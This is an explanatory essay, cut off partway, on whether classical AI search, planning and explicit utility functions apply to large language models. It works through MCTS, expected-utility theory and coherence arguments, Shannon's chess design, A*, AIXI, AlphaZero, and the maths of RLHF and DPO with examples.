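# Whether classical AI search and planning with explicit utility functions can be applied to large language models

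## What are search, planning and a utility function, and what does a language model do?

Search and planning are among the oldest methods in artificial intelligence. A program that uses them works out where its possible actions would lead before acting, then chooses one that leads to a good outcome. Many earlier systems judged outcomes with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, pick one, add it to the text, and repeat. Normally, no separate part of the program scores the outcomes of what they write while they run.

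Whether classical AI methods would work on large language models depends on whether one means search, planning or a utility function. These are easiest to see in an ordinary problem.

### A delivery round

A courier has a van, three parcels to deliver and a shift that ends at five. The *state* is everything that matters to the decision, which here means the van's location, the parcels still on board and the time. An *action* is something the courier can do in that state, such as driving to the next address. A *transition* is the step to the resulting state, in which the van is across town and it is twenty minutes later. A *world model* is whatever the courier uses to predict that step, such as a road map with average travel times or long experience of the town. When traffic is uncertain, the prediction is a set of possible next states with a probability for each.

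A *goal*, such as delivering all three parcels by five, divides states into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A utility function gives each state a score. It might add 10 points for each parcel that arrives on time and subtract 1 for each litre of fuel used. A planner can use these scores to choose between two delivery rounds that both meet the goal, or to find the least bad round when no round can meet it.

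A *value function* estimates how much utility the courier can still gain from a given state. At half past four, with two parcels left on opposite sides of town, the courier probably has time to deliver only one, so the value of that state is about 10, minus the fuel. The utility function defines how good an outcome is, while the value function predicts how much utility the courier will get, so it can be wrong about what will happen.

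A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible next action, in any state. "Always drive to the nearest address" is a policy. A courier who follows it does no planning, but may still do well if someone chose the rule carefully for that town.

The standard mathematical form of these ideas is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) lists its four components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model (the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s) and a reward function. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. A classical planner, in the narrow sense, handles a simpler case in which each action has one certain result. It takes a formal description of the starting state, the actions and the goal, and returns a sequence of actions that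 reaches the goal.

### Choosing under uncertainty

When an action can turn out in several ways, the usual rule is to compare expected utilities. The expected utility of an action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

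Suppose the courier can take either the slow but certain ring road, which has a utility of 6, or a bridge that might be closed. There is an 80% chance that the bridge is open and the round has a utility of 10, and a 20% chance that it is closed, in which case the van has to turn back and the utility is −5. The expected utility of the bridge is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, which is higher than 6, so the bridge is the better choice under the rule.

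If one of the parcels is medicine, so that turning back is worth −15 instead of −5, the sum becomes 8 − 3 = 5. The ring road is now the better choice, even though the roads haven't changed. It is the better choice whenever turning back is worth less than −10.

The choice also flips if the utilities keep their original values but the forecast changes. With −5 for a closed bridge, the two routes tie when the chance of an open bridge is about 73%, and below that the ring road is better. So a bad utility function and a bad world model can lead to the same mistake, and someone who sees only the van stuck at the bridge can't tell which one caused it.

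### Tree search

To compare actions with the formula, somebody must first list them and work out their consequences. This is easy for a single choice of road. For a sequence of choices, the possibilities form a tree. The current state is the root, and each action is a branch to a new state, which has branches of its own. Tree search explores these sequences before the program commits to a first step.

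The number of possible sequences soon becomes too large to search in full. Three parcels can be delivered in 6 different orders, and ten in 3,628,800. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and roughly 180 in Go (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021, *Monte Carlo Tree Search*), so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and over a billion in Go. One remedy is to stop at a fixed depth and use a value function to estimate how the rest of the game would turn out, which works well if a good value function exists. Another is to search the branches that look promising more than the others.

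Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) takes the second way. It builds its tree a little at a time, and each round has four steps:

1. Selection. The program starts at the root and walks down the part of the tree that it has already built, choosing a branch at each state, until it reaches a state with an action that it has not yet tried there.
2. Expansion. It tries that action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
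3. Simulation. From the new state it plays on to the end, in the simplest version with random actions, and notes the final score.
4. Backing up. It goes back along the path to the root, raises the visit count of every state on it by one, and works the new score into each state's average.

The program repeats this until its time runs out. Then it takes the action at the root with the most visits or the best average, which is usually the same action. It can stop after any round and still have an answer, and more rounds generally improve the answer. Versions with neural networks often change the third step. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, describes an evaluation phase in which the program estimates the value of a new state. A learned value function can make this estimate in place of the random playout.

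Everything depends on how the program chooses branches during selection. If it always follows the best average so far, one unlucky early playout can bury a good action for ever. If it spreads its trials evenly, it wastes most of them. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, borrowed a solution from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler with many machines faces the same dilemma. Their method, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), selects in state s the action a with the highest

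Q(s, a) + C × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average score of the trials that took action a in state s, so the first term is larger for actions that have scored well. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program took action a there. The second term is therefore large for actions with few trials and shrinks as they are tried more. It also grows slowly for an action that the program keeps passing over, because N(s) increases while N(s, a) stays the same. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. For scores between 0 and 1, Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual first value to test, though the best setting varies from game to game.

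Suppose a search has visited a state 100 times, trying action A 80 times with an average result of 0.6 and action B 20 times with an average of 0.5. With C = √2, the formula gives A about 0.94 and B about 1.18, so the search tries B next despite its lower average. With C = 0.2, the scores are about 0.65 and 0.60, so it tries A.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, the probability that UCT picks a wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of trials grows. The proof assumes a simulator that returns a next state and a reward for any state and action. The rewards must also measure what matters, because the search converges on whichever action scores best by them. MCTS can play a board game with no knowledge beyond the rules because the rules contain a perfect world model and a perfect statement of who won, but few problems outside games come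 with either.

### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. To turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the text is "The parcel arrived on" and only three tokens are possible, "time" with a score of 2, "Monday" with 1 and "foot" with 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

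The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Before converting the scores to probabilities, the program divides them by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "time" rises to about 87%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the program nearly always picks the top token. This loop produces the whole answer, including the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer. In the terms of the delivery round, the model is a policy, with the text so far as the state and the probabilities as a rule for choosing the next action.

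The scores come from the network's parameters, billions of numbers adjusted during training. In *pretraining*, the network processes a very large body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program computes a *loss* for each prediction, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token. If the text in the example continued with "time", the loss would be about 0.41; if it continued with "Monday", the loss would be about 1.41. The training program then shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times.

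After pretraining, a model continues text of any kind, good or bad. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of the behaviour they want and then by *reinforcement learning*. In this last stage, the model writes whole answers, which are scored by either a reward model (a second network, usually trained on people's comparisons of answers) or a verifier, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored well and lowers it for those in answers that scored badly. The scorer is normally not used when the finished model answers a user. The model runs the same loop of predicting and sampling as before, but with parameters changed by this training.

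### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Loss, reward, value and utility are all numbers that a program minimizes or maximizes. Writers often use the terms interchangeably, but the numbers are assigned to different things.

| Number | What it scores | Where it comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | How far a prediction was from the text that actually followed | Pretraining; lower is better |
| Reward | A step, or a finished answer | Reinforcement learning, and inside a planner's simulations |
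| Value | A state, by what is still reachable from it | During search, and in some training methods |
| Utility | An outcome, by how good it is | Wherever a system compares outcomes in order to choose |

Loss differs from utility more than reward does. A network that accurately predicts the next move in a badly played chess game has a low loss, whatever the move does to the player's chances. In games, reward and utility coincide, and Browne and colleagues use the same letter for the "reward function" of a decision process and the "utility function" of a game. In the delivery round, one could award the points parcel by parcel, and the utility of the round would be the sum of these rewards. With language models, reward and utility can differ more easily, because the reward in training is whatever the scorer measures, which may be only a proxy for what the developer wants. Training also uses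 the reward to adjust the parameters, whereas an explicit utility function is a separate part of the program that the system consults when it makes a choice.

### Three separate parts

A language model's work is easy to describe in the notation of search, and *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) does so for a range of tasks. In a reasoning problem, the state is the question plus the thoughts written so far, an action is one more thought, the transition appends that thought to the state, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. In code generation, an action can be a single token, and the reward can be the share of tests that the complete program passes. The survey also identifies three roles for a language model in such a search: it can propose actions (as a policy), estimate how promising a state is (as a value function), or predict what an action will lead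 to (as a transition model).

Under this translation, any program can predict perfectly how appending a sentence changes a text, but that is a prediction about the text, not the world it describes. Adding "the van crosses the bridge" doesn't move the van. For a proof or a sum, the text may be nearly all that matters, so the gap does little harm. In a conversation, which Li also includes, the next state contains the other person's reply, and the system can't take back a remark to try a different one.

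The question is whether three parts of classical planning transfer to language models. The utility function has to rank the outcomes of whatever people ask the model to do, the search procedure has to find good branches among a vast number of possible continuations, and the world model has to predict what follows from an action, in the text or outside it. A chess program has all three, but a developer working with a language model can supply one without the others. For example, sampling twenty answers and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest (*best-of-n*, with n = 20) adds an explicit score but almost no search. If a route planner uses a language model to estimate how long a bridge is likely to stay closed, the language model supplies part of the world model, and the planner keeps its own search and utilities.

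## Why was maximising an explicit utility function central to earlier AI?

The idea that the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility came to AI from economics. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. AI researchers adopted maximising expected utility as their standard for a good decision, and the field's main textbook defines a rational agent in much the same way. In practice, chess programs maximised a numerical score, but most early planning programs had a goal and no utility function.

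### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about choices between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as an 80% chance of an open bridge and a 20% chance of a closed one. It rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
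- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the agent's ranking, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.

The proof shows how to build the utility function. Suppose the courier's best outcome is to deliver three parcels on time, with a utility of 1, and the worst is to deliver none, with a utility of 0. To find the utility of delivering two, we offer the courier a choice between two deliveries for certain and a gamble between three and none, and vary the odds until the courier has no preference. If that happens at a 70% chance of three, two deliveries have a utility of 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.4 for one delivery.

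If a route has equal chances of two deliveries and one, independence lets the courier replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble. The route is therefore worth as much as a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% chance of the best outcome. Every other lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome in the same way. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the courier prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the theorem gives no way to add one person's utility to another's.

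An agent can satisfy the axioms without having a utility function inside it. A courier whose choices satisfy them may never have calculated anything, and an observer could still work out a utility function from those choices. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, defines a rational agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given what it has observed and what it already knows. A program made of fixed rules can also meet that definition if the rules are good enough. Putting an explicit utility function in the program is an engineering choice, and it is attractive because a single general algorithm can then choose well for any utility function a programmer supplies.

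### Money pumps

The usual argument that an agent should satisfy the axioms is the *money pump*, a series of trades in which an agent whose preferences violate them loses money and gains nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean charges $20 for each swap of contract. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and $60 less.

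A professor who knew all the offers in advance would swap only once, to the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for a small fee to leave the professor in the full post. If the professor refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the professor refuses again, the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer. The professor would accept the assistant post at the end, but prefers the associate post to it, and so would accept the associate post earlier. The professor prefers keeping the full post and paying the fee to taking the associate post, and so pays at the start. The professor could have kept the full post without paying by refusing every offer.

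This is a good argument against circular preferences. Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. His arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so most of the case depends on it.

### Must preferences be complete?

Completeness is also the axiom that critics doubt most, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about it themselves. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without it and found the axiom hard to accept even as an ideal. One of the theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by strengthening its assumptions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that an agent whose preferences are incomplete but satisfy the other standard axioms corresponds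 to a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. For example, a delivery firm might have one function for its customers and another for its fuel bill, and no preference between two options when the two functions rank the options differently.

In a single choice, a missing preference looks just like indifference, but adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever one gets an extra dollar. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person who can't decide between them may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar. No single utility function can represent this, because if the egg and the album had equal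 utilities, the dollar would break the tie.

Thornley disputes a claim that AI safety writers had repeated for about fifteen years, often as a step towards arguing that advanced AI would be dangerous. The claim is that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off in something it cares about and better off in nothing. He examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that are certain to lose money, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

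He also answers the money pump argument for completeness. Suppose an agent trades the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It had no preference against either trade, yet it has lost a dollar. The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

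Gustafsson replied that the agent has no reason to let the original egg affect its choice between the album and the egg less a dollar, because the original egg is no longer available by the second trade. His own argument for completeness uses a longer series of offers, in which a cautious agent with a gap in its preferences has to pay at the first step. That argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, whereas Thornley's policy makes it depend on past options too. Gustafsson adds that an agent could avoid the money pumps just as well by completing its preferences, so avoiding them is no special reason to adopt the policy.

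This is a fair reply about what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking how advanced artificial agents will behave. A programmer can store the options an agent has refused and bar it from accepting anything worse than them, and the agent will then keep its dollar whether or not it is rational. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) had already shown that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

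The essay *Why Not Subagents* offers a more practical reply, claiming that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make advance commitments that complete their preferences. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza, would prefer pepperoni, and has no preference between mushroom and anchovy. If it always keeps what it has, it will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and so miss a later chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Thornley answered in the comments that an agent that plans ahead will foresee the second swap and accept the first. The essay's defence was that real agents don't know which trades they will meet, and Thornley extended his rule to agents that can only assign probabilities to future trades. But he conceded that his agent might not object to acquiring the missing preferences, so its preferences may not stay incomplete.

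The disagreement is partly about words. One critic in the comments under Thornley's essay accepted that no theorem fits Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, but thought the definition odd. Both agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. That gives a program's designer a good reason to use a single utility function when they can write one that covers every outcome. It doesn't show that every capable system must have one, and it has no bearing on whether the function should be a separate part of the program.

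### A number for every chess position

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, described in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) how a general-purpose computer could play chess. He began with the perfect method, which was to follow every line of play to the end, score it +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and work backwards. Assuming about 30 legal moves in each position and about 40 moves per side, he estimated that there were 10^120 lines of play. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move.

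He therefore proposed to stop the search early and estimate how good each position is:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's, and the first five terms compare kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights, and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses. M is the number of legal moves. If White has an extra rook and five more legal moves, while Black has an extra bishop and an extra pawn, White's score is 5 + 0.5 − 3 − 1 = 1.5. The king's 200 points outweigh everything else, so the program treats checkmate as decisive.

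The program then assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score for White. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first. The utility function here is the result of the game. Shannon's formula is a value function, a rough guess at that result. He called its smaller coefficients his rough estimates.

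Shannon expected this program to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move even at one microsecond per evaluation. A chess master thinking aloud for the psychologist Adriaan de Groot considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon therefore added a second function to his improved design, for selecting which moves to explore. He also suggested that a higher-level program might one day adjust the evaluation function's coefficients according to the results of games.

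### Planners that had only a goal

Outside games, most programs did something simpler. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed from 1957, compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the van is on the wrong side of town, driving reduces the difference, but if the tank is empty, filling it first becomes a new goal. The program stopped when no differences remained, and it had no measure for comparing solutions.

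STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971 for a mobile robot called Shakey, gave planning a standard notation. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Driving from the depot to the bridge requires the van to be at the depot, makes "the van is at the bridge" true and makes "the van is at the depot" false. A goal is a set of facts, and any sequence of actions that makes them all true counts as a success, so if the goal is to deliver three parcels, a plan that delivers two fails just as one that delivers none does.

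The A* algorithm, which Peter Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, did optimise something. It finds the cheapest path to a goal by always extending the partial path with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of reaching point n, and h(n) is a *heuristic*, an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates. Straight-line distance is admissible for road travel, because no road is shorter than a straight line.

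With an admissible heuristic, the first complete path that A* accepts has the lowest possible cost. Suppose A* were about to accept a path that costs 12 when another costs 10. Some point on the lower-cost path would still be in its queue of points to extend. That point's g would be the true cost so far and its h no more than the true remaining cost, so its f would be at most 10, and A* would have chosen it first. The proof needs each step to cost at least some fixed positive amount, because otherwise the search could continue forever along steps of shrinking cost. If the heuristic overestimates, the guarantee no longer holds, though the search is often faster.

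A* minimises cost among paths that reach a goal, but it doesn't rank every possible outcome. Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, complained that plans in classical planning were still evaluated only by whether they achieved their goal, ignoring partial success and cost. They wrote that planning researchers had been slow to adopt utility models because these require optimisation, which most people thought was harder than finding any plan that works. Goals also have a computational advantage, because a planner can work backwards from the goal and ignore actions that don't contribute to it.

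Williamson and Hanks tried to keep that advantage. Their planner, PYRRHUS, gives each goal a value that stays constant until a deadline and then falls, and subtracts the cost of the resources the plan uses. While a plan is incomplete, PYRRHUS computes the highest utility that any completion of it could reach. Suppose the courier already has a full plan worth 25, and a partial plan has used 6 litres of fuel at one point per litre. Delivering all three parcels at 10 points each would give the partial plan a utility of at most 24, so the planner can drop it without finishing it. In tests on a simulated transport problem, finding the best plan was much easier than ordinary goal-seeking with some shapes of utility function and harder with others.

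Simon's deeper objection to maximising was that people and organisations often lack the information and computing power to find the best option. In 1956 he introduced the word *satisficing* for what they do instead. A satisficer sets an aspiration level for what is good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. A courier looking for a parking space does this, because seeing every space in town before choosing would take too long. Subtracting utility for each minute of searching doesn't make full maximisation practical, because working out the best moment to stop is another hard problem, and it requires knowing how likely a better space is. Planners that stopped at the first working plan were also satisficers, with the goal as their aspiration level.

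### Maximising under uncertainty

Markov decision processes were where expected utility most directly became an algorithm. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied them in the 1950s. The best achievable value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A program can start with any guess for each V(s) and apply the equation repeatedly. If γ is below 1, the guesses converge on the true values, and an optimal policy is then to choose the action that achieves the maximum in each state.

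Computing V(s) for every state is difficult because there can be so many states. A hundred locations, twenty parcels that are each either delivered or not, and 480 minutes in a shift make about 50 billion. Bellman called this problem the curse of dimensionality. Someone also has to supply the probabilities, or the program has to learn them by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward with unlimited computing power. AIXI doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so a program that is 10 bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under this mixture, assuming that it will choose in the same way at every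 later step. AIXI therefore combines an explicit utility function, exhaustive search and a world model that it has to learn.

No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can work out what every possible program will do. Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that used a form of MCTS and learned to play a simple version of Pac-Man. The theory also has weaknesses. Hutter had proved several kinds of optimality for AIXI, but in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that one of them holds for every policy and another depends on the programming language used to measure program length. AIXI also maximises a reward signal from outside, which may not track what its designer wanted, and it can't represent the possibility that something in the world might damage or alter it.

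### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind built the most successful descendants of Shannon's design. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone by playing against itself. It used the utility function Shannon had started from: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One neural network replaced both of Shannon's hand-written functions. It estimated how good a position was and which moves were worth examining, and MCTS used these estimates to choose a move. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against about 60 million for Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

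MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2019, also learned its world model, so its search worked without being given the rules for how the game would develop. Its network learned to predict only what the search needed: the reward, the value of the next situation and the moves worth trying. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set new records on a collection of 57 Atari video games. The utility function was the only part it didn't have to learn, because the board games supplied a result and the video games a score.

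### What the separate function was good for

An explicit utility function separates a program's goals from its information about the world. If the firm decides that fuel matters twice as much, a programmer can change one number without changing the road map or the search. Shannon noted that changing a few coefficients in his own design would make the machine play in a different style. In a program made of fixed rules, changing the goals can mean rewriting many of the rules, because each one mixes facts about the town with assumptions about what is worth doing there.

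A utility function also lets a program weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster, which a goal alone doesn't allow. It gives "optimal" a definite meaning, so people can prove theorems like the one for A*. But the guarantee holds in practice only if the program's inputs are accurate. A* finds the shortest route on the map it has, and if that map includes a bridge that has collapsed, the route may be useless.

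The function also makes mistakes easier to trace. When Shannon's program makes a bad move, a programmer can inspect the line of play it predicted and each term in the final position's score to see whether the search stopped too soon or the formula gave too much weight to mobility. AlphaZero's search still records which moves it examined and their estimated results, but the value of a position comes from millions of learned parameters and can't be explained by a list of terms.

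Much of the game programs' success came from the nature of board games. The rules provide a perfect world model and a clear winner, and programs can practise quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess against itself in about nine hours. MuZero was not given the rules, but it succeeded only because it could play an enormous number of games in a simulator, where bad moves do no harm.

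Shannon chose chess for much the same reasons. He hoped it would lead to machines for other tasks, including translating languages and orchestrating melodies, but he started with a problem whose moves and aim were both "sharply defined". A translation program can list possible next words, as a chess program lists moves, but translation has no equivalent of checkmate, so someone must first decide how to score a translation.

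## Does a language model already have a utility function?

A trained language model normally has no explicit utility function, because no part of the program scores outcomes while the model writes. But during training, developers first adjust the model to lower a loss and then to raise a reward, and researchers who ask models to choose between outcomes can often fit a utility function to the answers. People who claim language models have utility functions may mean the loss, the reward or the fitted function.

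### A score for predictions

In an online discussion titled *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, one participant answered yes, arguing that the model aims for the best next token, meaning the most likely one, and that a line of code in the training program measures this. Others replied that this line is only a training signal, and that once developers release the model with its parameters fixed, the score it computes can't affect anything the model writes.

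The loss also measures how good the predictions are, not how good the outcomes are, as in the case of the badly played chess game. Suppose that in the training text "The parcel arrived on" continues with "time" in 80% of cases and with "Monday" in 20%. A network that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. A network that gives "time" 99% and "Monday" 1% has an average loss of 0.93, because its loss is high whenever "Monday" turns up. Matching the frequencies in the text gives the lowest average loss, whether or not late parcels are bad. The network also can't lower its loss by steering events, because in pretraining the next token is already in the text.

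The pseudonymous writer janus built an influential argument on these facts in the essay "Simulators" (2022). A network trained to predict text learns to continue whatever text it receives, and its training text describes people with all sorts of aims. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. A good predictor would continue a cautious courier's diary with the ring road and a gambling courier's diary with the bridge. Utility functions fitted to the two couriers would differ, although the network's parameters are the same. So a predictor can imitate agents with any goals, competently or badly, without having those goals itself. A participant in the discussion took this to mean that predictive training lets developers build an AI system without choosing a utility function, even implicitly.

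Janus's argument fits pretrained models best. Developers train assistants further so that they mostly keep to one character, and that character's choices may be consistent enough for a utility function to describe.

The standard reply to janus is that any behaviour maximises something. If we score whatever the system does as 1 and everything else as 0, the system maximises its score. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) formalises this argument. If the utility function may depend on what the agent has observed, as well as on its action and the true state of the world, then every behaviour has some utility function that rationalises it, even if the agent has no beliefs. The paper's tests therefore exclude such functions.

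The reply is correct, but it applies equally to a stone, and nobody can write down the function without already knowing what the system will do. A participant in the discussion proposed a better criterion, which is whether a utility function shortens the description of the system's choices. For a chess program it does, because three numbers for win, draw and loss, together with the rules, predict many of its moves. For a language model, one has to fit a utility function to some of its choices and test how well the function predicts other choices that were not used in the model's training.

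### What fine-tuning maximises

Reinforcement learning after pretraining does maximise a score for whole answers. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the original one, partly because reward models make mistakes on unfamiliar answers. OpenAI used an objective of this kind in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

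E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer sampled from π, r(x, y) is its reward, and π₀ is the original model. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), summed over all answers y

It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the new model assigns more probability to answers that were unlikely under the original. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for differing from the original.

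The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* maximizes the objective.

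Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the formula multiplies their original probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each of these by their total, 1.98, gives the new probabilities.

| Answer | Reward | Original probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
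| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.035 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.962 |

The average reward rises from 0.4 to 1.02 at β = 1 and to 1.96 at β = 0.25. A program that maximised only reward would always answer C. At β = 1, that policy would score −0.30, which is its reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.30. The original model scores 0.4, and the best policy scores 0.68.

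So the ideal result of this training is a compromise between maximising the reward and staying close to the original model's probabilities. At β = 1 the ideal model still gives A more often than B, even though B has the higher reward, because the original model gave A so much more often. Yamin and colleagues include such models in a broad class of near-rational agents they call *perturbed utility maximisers*. These agents maximise expected utility minus a penalty that depends on their choice probabilities, in this case the KL penalty. Real training only approximates the ideal, because it samples a tiny fraction of the possible answers and the network can't represent every set of probabilities.

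### A reward hidden in the probabilities

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford turned the solution around. If a model is the best policy for some reward, the formula can be solved for that reward:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. This is useful because the training data consist of comparisons. A common assumption is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward with the logarithm of the ratio and adjusts the language model to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training.

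In the example with β = 1, the logarithm is ln(0.373 / 0.1) = 1.32 for C and ln(0.353 / 0.7) = −0.68 for A. The difference is 2, the same as the difference between their rewards, and it corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers C to A.

The subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model", but recovering the reward takes both the trained model and the original. The reward depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two models give an answer, so ranking answers by the trained model's probabilities alone can produce the wrong order. One can compute this ratio for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was trained on a reward, so the existence of an implicit reward proves very little. The DPO reward is meaningful because training fits it to people's comparisons of answers, and a developer can check whether it predicts new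 comparisons.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explained why a model trained on a reward does not use that reward later, by distinguishing direct from amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser, such as Shannon's chess program or MCTS, compares possible answers to the current problem by some objective and returns the best one it finds. Amortised optimisation uses a large number of other problems to train a function beforehand, which then goes straight from a problem to an answer.

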